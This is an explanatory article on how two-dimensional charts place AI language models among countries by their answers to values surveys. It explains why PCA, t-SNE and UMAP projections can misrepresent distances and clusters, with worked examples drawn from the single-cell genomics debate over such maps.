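# How far two-dimensional maps of AI model values can be trusted

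## How a map of model values is made and read

A map of AI model values is a two-dimensional chart that shows each language model as a dot. The dot's position depends on how the model answered questions about values, such as how important God is or whether abortion is ever justifiable. Many maps also include dots for countries or individual people, so that viewers can compare the models with them. "Values" here means only the pattern in a model's answers, leaving aside whether that pattern should be called values.

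In July 2026 The Economist printed a map of this kind that placed 25 leading models among the countries of the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers have given to people in more than 100 countries since 1981. The blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) reproduces long excerpts from the article. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* ranks the people, companies and countries that models favour. It gives the usual reason for caring about model values, which is that they have a growing influence on decisions in business, science and national security.

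### From question to dot

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots countries using answers to ten survey questions. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, trust, taking part in politics), and the vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values.

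Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o, for example, one of the five models, to answer as "an average human being". They then gave it a survey question and the permitted answers, and asked it to reply with the answer alone. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero so that it would almost always give its likeliest answer. They then repeated the ten questions with nine other wordings of the instruction ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on), because small changes in phrasing can shift a model's answers.

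Most of the answers are numbers, such as 1 to 4 for happiness and 1 to 10 for the importance of God. Three are not: a letter for whether the respondent has ever signed a petition, a choice of two national goals out of four, and a choice of up to five qualities, out of eleven, that children should learn at home. The World Values Survey publishes rules for converting these into scores. GPT-4o's answers then form a list of ten numbers for each wording of the instruction. Each list is an answer vector, which records the answers of one model, person or country with one number per question or value scale.

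An answer vector can also be built without a questionnaire. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, because models tend to answer direct questions inconsistently. In a fresh conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description of each figure was, on a five-point scale. The researchers had tagged the figures by what they supported or opposed, such as the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. This gave 61 numbers for each model in each language tested.

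In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used the World Values Survey, but asked 242 of its questions in 625 different contexts each. They recorded the probability the model gave to every permitted answer rather than a single reply. They then marked each question as counting for, counting against or having no bearing on each of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as power, tradition and hedonism. Adding up the results reduced the 242 questions to ten numbers before any map was drawn. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses probabilities. The model responds to a written scenario, and a linear rule rescales the probability of its answer to the range of the matching survey question.

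Ten numbers fix a point in a space of ten dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. This is the full space: one dimension for each number in the answer vector, before any flattening. Nobody can picture it, but distance in it works as in school geometry. Subtract one answer vector from the other number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

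distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₀ − b₁₀)²)

Tao and colleagues first standardise each answer so that a question with a ten-point scale doesn't outweigh one with only two options. They subtract the average human answer and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread. If people averaged 7 on the question about God, with a standard deviation of 3 (invented figures), a model that answered 4 would score −1. In the full ten-dimensional space, two models are 1 apart if they differ by one standard deviation on a single question and agree on the other nine, and √10, or about 3.2, apart if they differ by that much on all ten.

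Zhang and colleagues' full space has ten dimensions and Buyl and colleagues' has 61, but in both cases a good deal of detail was lost before the vector was constructed.

A projection is any rule that turns points in the full space into points on a flat map. In Tao and colleagues' version the rule multiplies each of the ten standardised answers by a weight and adds the products. It does this twice, with one set of weights for the horizontal position and another for the vertical. A last step stretches and shifts the two sums to match the map as the World Values Survey Association publishes it:

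horizontal = 1.81 × first sum + 0.38

vertical = 1.61 × second sum − 0.01

One unit of distance on the map is called a map unit. GPT-4o's single dot is an average over the ten wordings of the instruction. Each country's dot is calculated the same way and looks the same on the page, but it summarises about 3,500 survey responses on average.

### Where the axes come from

Tao and colleagues got the weights from principal component analysis (PCA), which they ran on the human survey answers before involving any model. Those answers form a cloud of points in the full space. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud spreads most and then, at right angles to it, the direction with the most remaining spread. The map shows where each point falls along these two directions, which Tao and colleagues also rotate to make them easier to label. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*,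 a review of such methods, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) trace the earliest flat picture of this sort they could find to a 1960 paper on the shells of 48 turtles.

Because PCA uses straight directions, each map coordinate is a weighted sum of the answers, which makes the map comparatively easy to check. Anyone who has the weights can work out how far a dot would move if the model changed one answer, and the movement is the same wherever the dot starts. PCA can also supply a third direction and a fourth, but maps use two because a page has two dimensions. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), by the developer Anthropic, uses four axes to compare the company's own Claude models across 300,000 conversations.

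The two neighbour embeddings in common use are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). For every point, the program finds which other points lie nearest in the full space. It then places dots on the page and moves them in many small steps, so that neighbours in the full space end up as neighbours on the page while other dots move apart. The resulting map largely fails to preserve long distances. The method produces no list of weights, so there is no formula for recovering a model's answers from its position, and left, right, up and down have no meaning of their own. The user also has to choose roughly how many neighbours the program considers for each point, a setting called perplexity in t-SNE and the number of neighbours in UMAP.

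Most published maps that place models among countries are based on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and so on PCA or a similar method. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeats Tao and colleagues' procedure with 88 countries instead of 107. Buyl and colleagues also used PCA, but they fitted it to the models' own vectors. Their first direction accounts for 54.7% of the variance and their second for 11.3%. They described the horizontal axis as running, broadly, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, but only after seeing which tags contributed in each direction. Their map includes no human respondents, so it can show how models differ from one another but not how they differ from people.

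Zhang and colleagues' map is a UMAP of 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents, and the human data determine its layout. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between a model and a national population in the ten-dimensional space, but they measure the "radius" of a model's answers, meaning how widely they scatter, on the two-dimensional map. They warn readers not to confuse the two measurements.

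The political compass looks much like these maps but is made differently. Its horizontal axis runs from economic left to right, and its vertical axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The questionnaire's designer decided in advance how many points each answer earns on each axis, so the axes don't depend on how respondents answer. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a chart of this type to compare models' default positions with the positions they take when playing assigned characters. The Economist's article includes a second chart, with an economic and a social axis, that adapts a scoring method from the political scientist Lee Drutman.

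A chart can have the Inglehart-Welzel labels and still be the same kind of map as the compass. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) keeps the ten questions and the two axes but drops the fitted weights. Each axis is an equally weighted average of its standardised components, so that only differences in the answers can separate a model from a population. Its coordinates are not in the same units as those on Tao and colleagues' map, although the axis labels are the same, so positions can't be transferred directly from one map to the other.

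### What a viewer takes from the picture

People automatically read closeness on a map as similarity. De Bodt and colleagues link this to the Gestalt principles of perception, by which objects close together look alike and objects in separate areas look distinct. They value two-dimensional maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test by other means, but they concede that a misleading visual impression is hard to disregard.

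That matters most when someone acts on the map. Tao and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic assessment of the outputs of a system too opaque to inspect from inside. The auditor could be a regulator, a developer, or a company choosing which model to buy. Springer Nature Communities' *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes something close to this for public bodies such as AESIA, Spain's AI agency. The method, not yet fully worked out, is to choose values from the World Values Survey, ask AI systems about them in a standard way, and compare the answers with those of national samples. Buyers have also begun to take an interest. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), writing about The Economist's map, suggested that companies may need to consider a model's worldview alongside its price and speed.

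Tunguz inferred from distance on the map that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are "near-twins". An auditor who accepted this might test GPT-4o thoroughly and approve DeepSeek R1 based on the result, or approve replacing one with the other. But two dots can touch even when the models' answer vectors differ on a question to which the projection gives little weight. Replacing one model with the other would then change the answers to that question without anyone having checked them.

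After noticing a few close dots, a viewer starts to see groups. Mohammad Atari, whose team plotted ChatGPT as if it were a country on a map of countries, told IT Brief UK that the analysis can "detect communities of countries that go together"; ChatGPT fell in the Western one. An auditor short of time would test one model from each group and assume that the rest behave alike. Viewers also look for causes, and Tunguz suggested that some models sit very close together because they share training data and had similar human labellers. If the projection created the grouping, the auditor has skipped models that needed their own test, and there is no real grouping for the proposed cause to explain.

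Readers use the axis labels to infer a model's values from its position on the map. When Tunguz describes Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as "a traditional independent", he takes the word "traditional" from an axis label. A regulator might set a limit along such an axis, and a developer might retrain a model until its dot moved towards the middle. If the label fitted people's answers well but models' answers badly, the retraining would change something other than the value the regulator meant to limit.

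A model's position among countries has the most obvious commercial and legal use. Tao and colleagues treat the distance between a model's dot and a country's dot as the model's cultural bias with respect to that country, and a national regulator could use the same distance as a test. Tunguz argues that marketing copy and customer support should match the values of the people they address, and a firm following that advice would choose the model whose dot is nearest its market. If the position is wrong, customers get a model that is certified as matching their values but answers differently from them. A cruder error is to treat positions further up or to the right as better. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recommends reading the Inglehart-Welzel map as a set of relations between countries rather than a ranking.

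On some maps, models appear to sit where there are no people. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their map that advanced models converge on a region outside the observed range of human values, and they argue that such models cannot stand in for people in social research. On The Economist's map, as Why Evolution Is True describes it, most models lie further towards the secular and self-expression ends than the countries in the same quarter of the chart. This is a weaker result, because a country's dot is an average and many of its citizens are far away from it. A model can therefore sit beyond every country and still answer as some actual people do.

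An auditor who believed the stronger claim would bar models from simulating survey respondents and might order retraining to bring their values back within the human range. If the projection created the gap between models and humans, the developer would be paying only to change the model's position on the map. But if the auditor dismisses a real gap, opinion researchers will keep polling simulated respondents who don't resemble real people.

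## Distance: what is lost when many dimensions become two

Three points on a sheet of paper can all be the same distance from one another if they form an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that distance from all three has to sit off the page, making a pyramid. Each extra dimension makes room for one more point, so ten dimensions can hold eleven. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), which introduced the method, uses these eleven points to show that no flat map can reproduce every distance in ten-dimensional data.

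Eleven models can all be equally far apart in their answers to ten survey questions. Suppose each of ten models scores 0, the average human answer, on nine of the questions and 1 on the remaining one, which is different for each model. Any two of these models then differ by 1 on exactly two questions, so every pair is √2, or about 1.4, apart. An eleventh model that scores −0.23 on every question is also about 1.4 away from each of them. A flat map has to put some of the eleven dots closer together than others, so a viewer will see neighbours and outsiders even though no two models are more alike than any other two.

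Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, work out how large this error must be. If n points lie on a plane, D is the largest distance between any two of them and d is the smallest, then

D/d ≥ √((n − 2)/2)

Chari and Pachter prove the formula in a supplement by comparing areas. Since no two points are closer than d, discs of radius d/2 around the points do not overlap. The parts of these discs that lie inside the outline of the whole set have a combined area of at least πd²(n − 2)/8. A shape that is nowhere wider than D has an area of at most πD²/4, and comparing the two areas gives the formula. For eleven points the ratio is at least 2.1, so even the best flat drawing of eleven equally different models makes one pair look more than twice as far apart as another.

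### A rule that works in one direction

PCA keeps two directions and drops the rest, so very different models can appear in the same place on the map. It isn't designed to find the layout that best preserves the distances between pairs of models.

Take a questionnaire with four questions and a map with these weights:

horizontal: (½, ½, ½, ½)

vertical: (½, ½, −½, −½)

Model A's answer vector is (1, −1, 1, −1). Model B gives the opposite answer to every question, so its vector is (−1, 1, −1, 1). Their positions are:

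A: horizontal = ½(1 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 0, vertical = ½(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0

B: horizontal = ½(−1 + 1 − 1 + 1) = 0, vertical = ½(−1 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 0

Models A and B both land on (0, 0), although they differ by 2 on each of the four questions and so are actually √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 apart. A third model, C, scores 1 on every question and lands at (2, 0). It agrees with A on two questions and is only 2.8 from A in the full space. A is therefore closer to C than to B, but the map shows A and B as identical and C as different.

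A and B differ only along the direction with weights (½, −½, ½, −½), which the map leaves out. A scores 2 along it and B scores −2. PCA would drop this direction if the people whose answers it was fitted to seldom differed along it.

Each set of weights in the example has length 1, meaning that the squares of its weights add up to 1, and the two sets are at right angles. A projection with these properties is an orthogonal linear projection, and PCA in its basic form is one. With ten questions, eight more directions of the same kind complete the set. Pythagoras's theorem then splits the distance between any two models into a part that appears on the map and a part that doesn't:

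(full distance)² = (map distance)² + (hidden distance)²

The hidden part can't be less than zero, so two models are at least as far apart in the full space as their dots are on the map. Even models whose dots are close together may be as far apart as the answer scales allow.

An auditor can therefore use such a map to reject a model whose answers differ from a country's average, but not to confirm that a model's answers match it. Tao and colleagues measure cultural bias as the distance between a model's dot and a country's dot, and the real difference is at least that large. A developer who retrains a model until its dot sits on a country's dot has changed two weighted sums, but may have left the differences in the other eight directions unchanged or made them larger.

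Stretching the axes changes the units in which this rule holds. Tao and colleagues multiply the horizontal sum by 1.81 and the vertical sum by 1.61. (They also add constants, but these move every dot equally and so don't affect distances.) If both sets of weights have length 1 and are at right angles, then one horizontal map unit represents a distance of at least 1/1.81 = 0.55 in the full space, and one vertical map unit at least 1/1.61 = 0.62. Dividing a map distance by the larger factor gives a minimum that holds in every direction, so models whose dots are 3 map units apart are at least 1.66 apart in the full space. The unequal stretch can also reverse a close comparison, because a horizontal gap of 1.05 map units represents a smaller minimum distance than a vertical gap of 1.

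Analysts often also scale each sum to have a standard deviation of 1 among respondents. This usually makes the weights smaller, which makes the real minimum distance larger than these figures. If an axis averages five standardised answers, each weight is one fifth, and two models that are 1 apart on the axis are at least √5, or about 2.2, apart across the five answers.

Closeness on a PCA map can still be weak evidence of similarity if the analyst fitted PCA to the points on the map. The two directions then capture the same share of the average squared distance between points as they do of the variance. Buyl and colleagues' two directions capture 66% of the variance among their models, which leaves 34% hidden. If the hidden difference between two models is unrelated to the visible one, two models whose dots coincide will typically be 58% (√0.34) as far apart as two models picked at random,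 which is closer than average but far from identical.

The same calculation gives much worse results for some of the examples in de Bodt and colleagues' review. In a set of mouse brain cells, already reduced to 50 dimensions, two directions capture 49.1% of the variance, so two cells whose dots coincide would typically be 71% as far apart as a random pair. In a set of human genomes, two directions capture 5.8% and the figure rises to 97%, so closeness on the map is almost no evidence of closeness in the original data.

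For maps like Tao and colleagues', we can't do this calculation from the published share of variance, because that share describes variation among people. Models might differ mainly in ways that people don't, and PCA fitted to data from people will tend to drop those differences.

### Why neighbour embeddings don't follow the rule

t-SNE is not designed to reproduce distances. For each point i, it converts the distance to every other point j into a probability that i would choose j as its neighbour:

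p(j given i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance in the full space, and σᵢ is a scale that the program sets separately for each point so that every point has roughly as many neighbours as the perplexity setting requires. σᵢ is therefore smaller for points in crowded regions than for points in empty ones. The program then computes probabilities in a similar way from the positions of the dots on the page, and moves the dots to reduce the mismatch with the original probabilities. The penalty for placing near neighbours far apart is much heavier than the penalty for placing distant points close together.

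On the page, t-SNE uses a different formula, in which similarity falls off as 1/(1 + distance²). Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because of what they call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. A point in ten dimensions can therefore have far more points at a moderate distance from it than the page can fit at the right distance. The new formula lets the program put them much further out. If we ignore the step that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the similarity that the exponential formula (with 2σ² = 1) gives to points 0.5 apart belongs to points 0.53 apart on the page, while the similarity it gives to points 2 apart belongs to points 7.3 apart.

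Because the map stretches moderate distances in this way, a large gap on it no longer sets a minimum for the real distance. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. The addition multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of the formula for p by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. Suppose one pair of points is 1 apart and another is 3 apart. Adding 100 to their squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109. t-SNE produces the same map, even though the distances are now 10.05 and 10.44, which are nearly equal, when one used to be three times the other.

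Every picture t-SNE can produce could therefore have come from points that are almost exactly equidistant, as Bergam and colleagues prove. But such points generally need one dimension fewer than their number, so 25 models would need 24 dimensions, more than a ten-question survey provides. The proof therefore doesn't show that every t-SNE map of ten-question data could have come from nearly equidistant models. It does show which information t-SNE ignores, regardless of the number of questions.

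Sizes can be distorted even when the original data has few dimensions. *t-viSNE* (2020), which describes a tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, gives an example of three groups of points in five dimensions, each with a different spread. A PCA map shows the differences clearly, while t-SNE draws three groups that look basically identical. This happens because t-SNE uses a separate σ for each point, which enlarges dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. UMAP also fits a separate scale to each point, which is a reason to doubt the "radius" that Zhang and colleagues measure on their UMAP of models and survey respondents. Two models could have equal radii on that map and scatter very differently in the ten-dimensional space.

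*Ptolemy* (2026), a paper about a UMAP map of data analyses, advises readers to take a long distance to mean only that two items are unrelated, not that they are "twice as unrelated" as another pair. Many researchers don't follow such advice. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) describes misreading distances between groups as one way published research misuses these methods. *Ptolemy* also calls closeness on a UMAP map reliable, but geneticists' measurements cast doubt on that claim.

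### The elephant dispute

Researchers in single-cell genomics record how active each gene is in individual cells. In the data that Chari and Pachter analysed, about 2,000 numbers typically describe each cell. Researchers usually reduce these to about 50 with PCA and then to two with t-SNE or UMAP. Biologists use the resulting maps to judge which cells are alike and how cell types are related. Chari and Pachter tested whether the maps are reliable enough for this.

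They first found each cell's 30 nearest cells in the full space and its 30 nearest on the map, then calculated the Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. For a single cell, a distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. When they compared the map with the intermediate 50-dimensional PCA space, the average was above 0.8, which corresponds to fewer than 10 shared neighbours. The PCA space had already lost many of the original neighbours, especially in the larger datasets.

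Next they ranked cell types by their distance from one another. The correlation between the rankings on the map and in the full space was 0.4 or lower, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At 0.4, the map puts about 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

A search of one dataset found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far from one another. Some groups were tight and others widely spread, but they looked the same on the UMAP. In the two datasets measured, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group rose between 4-fold and 200-fold. Even groups of three can be distorted, because a flat map has room for three equidistant points but can't keep the distances equal in millions of overlapping groups at once.

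In their best-known test, Chari and Pachter arranged cells in the shape of an elephant. Their program, Picasso, trains a neural network to place every cell on a chosen outline while keeping enough information in the two coordinates to reconstruct the cell's gene activity. They compared the elephant-shaped map with t-SNE, UMAP and PCA on three datasets, measuring how well the distances between cell types and the spread within each type correlated with those in the full space. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on distances between types, and better on spread within types. They concluded that the shapes in such maps are arbitrary and that the maps are "counter-productive" for exploring data.

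Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant comparison and got the same result. Their objection is to the choice of measures. Both of Chari and Pachter's measures in that test reward a map for preserving distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't aim to do, and the two-dimensional PCA map scored best on them. Biologists mostly want to see which cells belong together, so Lause and colleagues added four measures of that:

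| Measure | What it captures | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour accuracy | How often the ten nearest dots belong to the same cell type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Neighbour recall | How many of the ten nearest dots are among the ten nearest cells in the full space | Above 15% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score | How compact and separate the cell types look | Higher by more than 0.3 | |
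| Adjusted mutual information | How well groups found on the map match the cell types, corrected for chance | Higher by more than 0.25 | |

The cell-type labels used in this reply may have favoured maps that show clusters, because researchers in the original studies had used clustering programs to define the types. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset in which they knew the true types. PCA again preserved distances best, and only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

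They also found that cell types look much more separate on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than they are in the full space. They think distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor guide and may not be worth preserving. A critic could take the same finding as a sign that the maps exaggerate the separation between groups.

Both sides accept that two-dimensional maps distort distances and that researchers shouldn't use positions on the map for further calculations. They disagree about whether to use the maps for exploring data. Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses, provided that researchers then test the hypotheses on the full data, while Chari and Pachter would rather have analysts work in the higher-dimensional space and draw figures for specific questions. A review by De Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak and one of UMAP's developers, found the same trade-off across four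 datasets, with t-SNE preserving local structure best and PCA and a related distance-preserving method preserving global structure best.

Lause and colleagues make the stronger case about the elephant. A map on which more than 90% of a cell's neighbours are of its own type isn't arbitrary. But their defence relies on cells of the same type being interchangeable. A biologist loses nothing if the map replaces a neuron's true neighbour with another neuron of the same type. Someone comparing AI models, however, needs to know whether two particular models are close. If the map puts GPT-4o beside DeepSeek R1 when GPT-4o's true nearest neighbour is some other model, the error matters, even if all three belong to one broad group. The relevant measure for comparing particular models is recall, which was below 40% for every method Lause and colleagues tested.

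### Can a flat map at least keep neighbours together?

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that for most conceivable patterns of neighbours, no program could avoid poor recall. Poor recall in a map may therefore not be the fault of the program that made it.

They ignore distances and keep only a list of which pairs are neighbours, which they treat as a graph: n points with a link between each neighbouring pair. A map preserves the graph if there is some radius r such that all linked pairs are less than r apart and all unlinked pairs are at least r apart. Their theorem for ordinary (Euclidean) space is that, out of all possible graphs on n points, a fraction of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ needs at least

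n/15 − 1/4

dimensions. For 100 points this is more than six dimensions. For the 25 models on The Economist's map it is 1.4, so the theorem doesn't rule out a flat map there. It starts to do so at a few dozen points.

The theorem holds for "almost all graphs" when every possible pattern of links counts equally, as if a coin toss decided whether to link each pair of points. Survey data don't produce patterns like that. Zhang and colleagues' map includes about 95,000 respondents, for whom the formula gives more than 6,300 dimensions. But the respondents' answer vectors have only ten dimensions, and if "neighbour" means anyone within a fixed distance, those ten dimensions preserve every neighbour by definition, so their graph must be one of the rare exceptions.

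Snoeck and colleagues prove weaker results under other conditions. If the map may use any notion of distance, and may let neighbours and non-neighbours overlap somewhat, the number of dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of n. At 100 points, even without overlap, that bound is below one dimension, so it rules nothing out. The requirement of n/15 dimensions also disappears if every point has the same small number of neighbours, which is closer to how t-SNE and UMAP treat data. Groups in the data lower the requirement, but they remove most of it only if nearly all members of a group are neighbours of one another. Under the theorems, a map fails if it gets a single pair wrong. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how many neighbours a flat map could get right.

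Ten questions are still enough to cause failure, as a version of one of their examples shows. A central model is at the human average on every question. Each of 20 other models differs from it by one step, up or down, on a single question, and no two differ in the same way. Each of the 20 is 1 away from the central model and at least 1.4 away from the rest. If "neighbour" means closer than 1.2, all 20 are neighbours of the central model and none are neighbours of one another.

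On a flat map, any two of these outer dots would have to be further from each other than either is from the centre, so they would have to be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre. At most five dots can fit around the centre that way. The map must therefore either place most of the 20 too far from a model they resemble or place models close together that aren't neighbours.

### From thousands of genes to ten questions

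The genomics results apply only partly to maps of model values, and in some respects they are probably too pessimistic. The main difference is that in data with thousands of dimensions, all distances tend to become similar. De Bodt and colleagues explain that this happens because each distance is the sum of so many small differences that they average out. If the measurements were independent and normally distributed, distances between random pairs would vary by about 23% around their mean with ten questions, and by less than 2% with 2,000 genes. Real genes are correlated, so the contrast is less extreme in practice. Lause and colleagues argue that the original distances may not be worth preserving, but this argument is much weaker for a ten-question survey, where the distances still separate similar models from dissimilar ones.

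One of Chari and Pachter's numbers doesn't apply to maps of AI model values at all. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the claim that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% takes at least 1,842 dimensions. The lemma shows only that 1,842 dimensions are enough for any set of 10,000 points, not that every such set needs that many. Data from ten questions never need more than ten dimensions.

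PCA should also do better with surveys than it did with cells. In Lause and colleagues' test, it kept fewer than 5% of neighbours when reducing about 2,000 dimensions to two. Reducing ten dimensions to two discards less, but how much less depends on how closely the answers to the World Values Survey are correlated, which can't be determined from genomics data.

Pythagoras's theorem holds for any number of questions above two, so an orthogonal PCA map of model values can shrink the distance between two models but never increase it. With models A and B, four questions were enough for two different models to land on the same point. Since there are only 25 models, anyone who has the answer vectors can avoid this problem by computing all 300 pairwise distances in the full space. Tunguz's suggestion that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are near-twins is a claim about one of those distances, and the map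 can't confirm it.

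## Clusters: when the groups on a map are in the data

A cluster is a set of points that lie closer to one another than to points outside the set. The dots on a map can form a cluster even when the answer vectors they represent do not. The silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping of the vectors fits this definition.

For any one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is

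s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over all points. A score near 1 means compact groups far apart, and a score near 0 means groups that hardly separate. A negative score means that points typically lie closer to another group than to their own. Somebody has to propose the groups first, by developer for example, because the formula only rates them.

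Suppose ten models fall into two groups of five, with a distance of 1 between any two models in the same group and 3 between any two in different groups. Answers to ten survey questions can produce these distances. Then a = 1 and b = 3, so every model scores (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67.

A high score doesn't prove that there is a gap between the groups. If many models lay evenly along a straight line and an analyst cut the line in half, the two halves would score about 0.63, nearly as much as the ten models. Groups separated by a gap can also contain models with low scores. Suppose there were two parallel rows of ten models, with neighbours in a row 1 apart and the rows 3 apart. A model at the end of a row would be on average 5 away from the rest of its own row and 5.7 from the other row, so it would score only 0.13.

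Some researchers define clusters in a way that suits such rows. *Topological stratification of continuous genetic variation in large biobanks* groups people by linking each one to others nearby, and notes that a group can then be a long chain whose two ends are not closely related. An auditor who tests one model to represent the whole group needs a compact group rather than a chain.

### How t-SNE draws a group

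t-SNE first turns the distances between the ten models into neighbour probabilities, using a separate local scale σᵢ for each model i (see section 2). To set that scale, it calculates the entropy H of the model's probabilities, a measure in bits of how evenly they are spread, and adjusts σᵢ until 2 to the power H equals the chosen perplexity. If a model's probability were split equally among k neighbours, with none for the rest, its perplexity would be exactly k. With the perplexity set to 5, σ is 1.14 for all ten models. Each model's neighbour probabilities are then 0.236 for each of its four group-mates and 0.011 for each of the five models in the other group.

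The probability calculated from model i to model j may differ from the one calculated from j to i, because the two models can have different scales. The program adds the two probabilities and divides by 2n, where n is the number of models. Each pair then has one number, pᵢⱼ, and the whole table adds up to 1.

The similarity qᵢⱼ of two dots on the page comes from the heavy-tailed (slowly falling) formula 1/(1 + distance²), again scaled so that the table adds up to 1. The program then moves the dots to reduce the quantity

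Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two tables are identical. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, meaning two neighbours that the map puts too far apart, adds 0.023 to the sum. A pair with the two values reversed, which the map puts too close together, takes off 0.002. Crowding strangers together has a cost only indirectly: since the q's must add up to 1, the true neighbours get less.

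Early on, the program inflates the p's so that neighbours bunch together. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that this phase is asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard technique for sorting data into groups. The program then moves the dots in small steps until no small step improves the fit, so it may stop before reaching the best possible layout.

We can work out the best layout for the ten models by hand. Each model's probability for a group-mate is 21.8 times its probability for an outsider. The similarities on the page have the same ratio if the five models of one group all sit on one spot and the other five sit on another spot 4.56 units away, since 1 + 4.56² = 21.8. The two tables then match exactly, and the divergence is zero. The ideal t-SNE map of these ten models is therefore two dots, with a silhouette of 1, although in the data any two models in the same group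 are a third as far apart as models in different groups.

### How UMAP differs

Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) explains that UMAP builds a network of neighbours and then draws it. For each point, the program keeps only the k nearest neighbours (15 by default). It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from all k distances and gives each neighbour a weight that falls exponentially with the remainder. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, no matter how far away it is. A scale set separately for each point, like t-SNE's σ, makes the k weights add up to the base-2 logarithm of k, which is 3.9 for 15 neighbours.

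Two points may be on each other's lists with different weights, v and w. UMAP treats these as the chances of a link in each direction and combines them as v + w − vw, so two weights of 0.5 become 0.75. It then arranges the dots so that a similar network, calculated from their positions on the page, matches the first one as closely as possible. Strong links pull dots together, and missing links push them apart. De Bodt and colleagues also describe t-SNE as a balance of attraction and repulsion, and they identify UMAP's stronger attraction as the main difference between the methods. The stronger attraction produces tighter groups with clearer gaps.

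If UMAP uses four neighbours for each of the ten models, each model's neighbours are all in its own group, so the network has no links between the groups. The network therefore doesn't record how far apart the groups are, and it would be the same if they were 1.1 apart instead of 3.

Neither program preserves a group's size or density, because both fit a separate scale around every point. UMAP's designers, quoted by Topos Institute, warn that if data are loose in one region and dense in another, UMAP will try to put the two "on an even footing". A group's area on the map tends to reflect its number of points, so a developer with 20 models would seem to have more varied models than one with five.

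### The same map from strong and weak groups

t-SNE can't measure the strength of a grouping, because it ignores any constant added to all the squared distances (section 2). For the ten models, the squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between groups. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 109, so the distances become a = 10.05 within a group and b = 10.44 between groups. The silhouette drops from 0.67 to (10.44 − 10.05)/10.44 = 0.04, but t-SNE still draws two dots 4.6 units apart.

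Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with groups and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette is that fraction of the original's and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs at every perplexity. A map with a perfect silhouette of 1 can come from data with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero.

Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's groups were far weaker than the original's, yet the two t-SNE maps were practically indistinguishable. The UMAP maps also looked broadly the same, although the groups moved around. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many analysts do, breaks the exact cancellation, but in simulations they still found series of datasets with similar maps and very different silhouettes.

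The impostor keeps the rank order of the distances, however. In the shifted example, every model is still closer to all its group-mates than to any outsider, so the groups on the t-SNE map are in the data if we consider only which models are nearest to which. But the map can't show whether belonging to a group makes much difference. If the distances are 1 within a group and 3 between groups, an auditor could reasonably let one model represent its group. If they are 10.05 and 10.44, the auditor would learn almost as little from that model about its group-mates as about the other five models.

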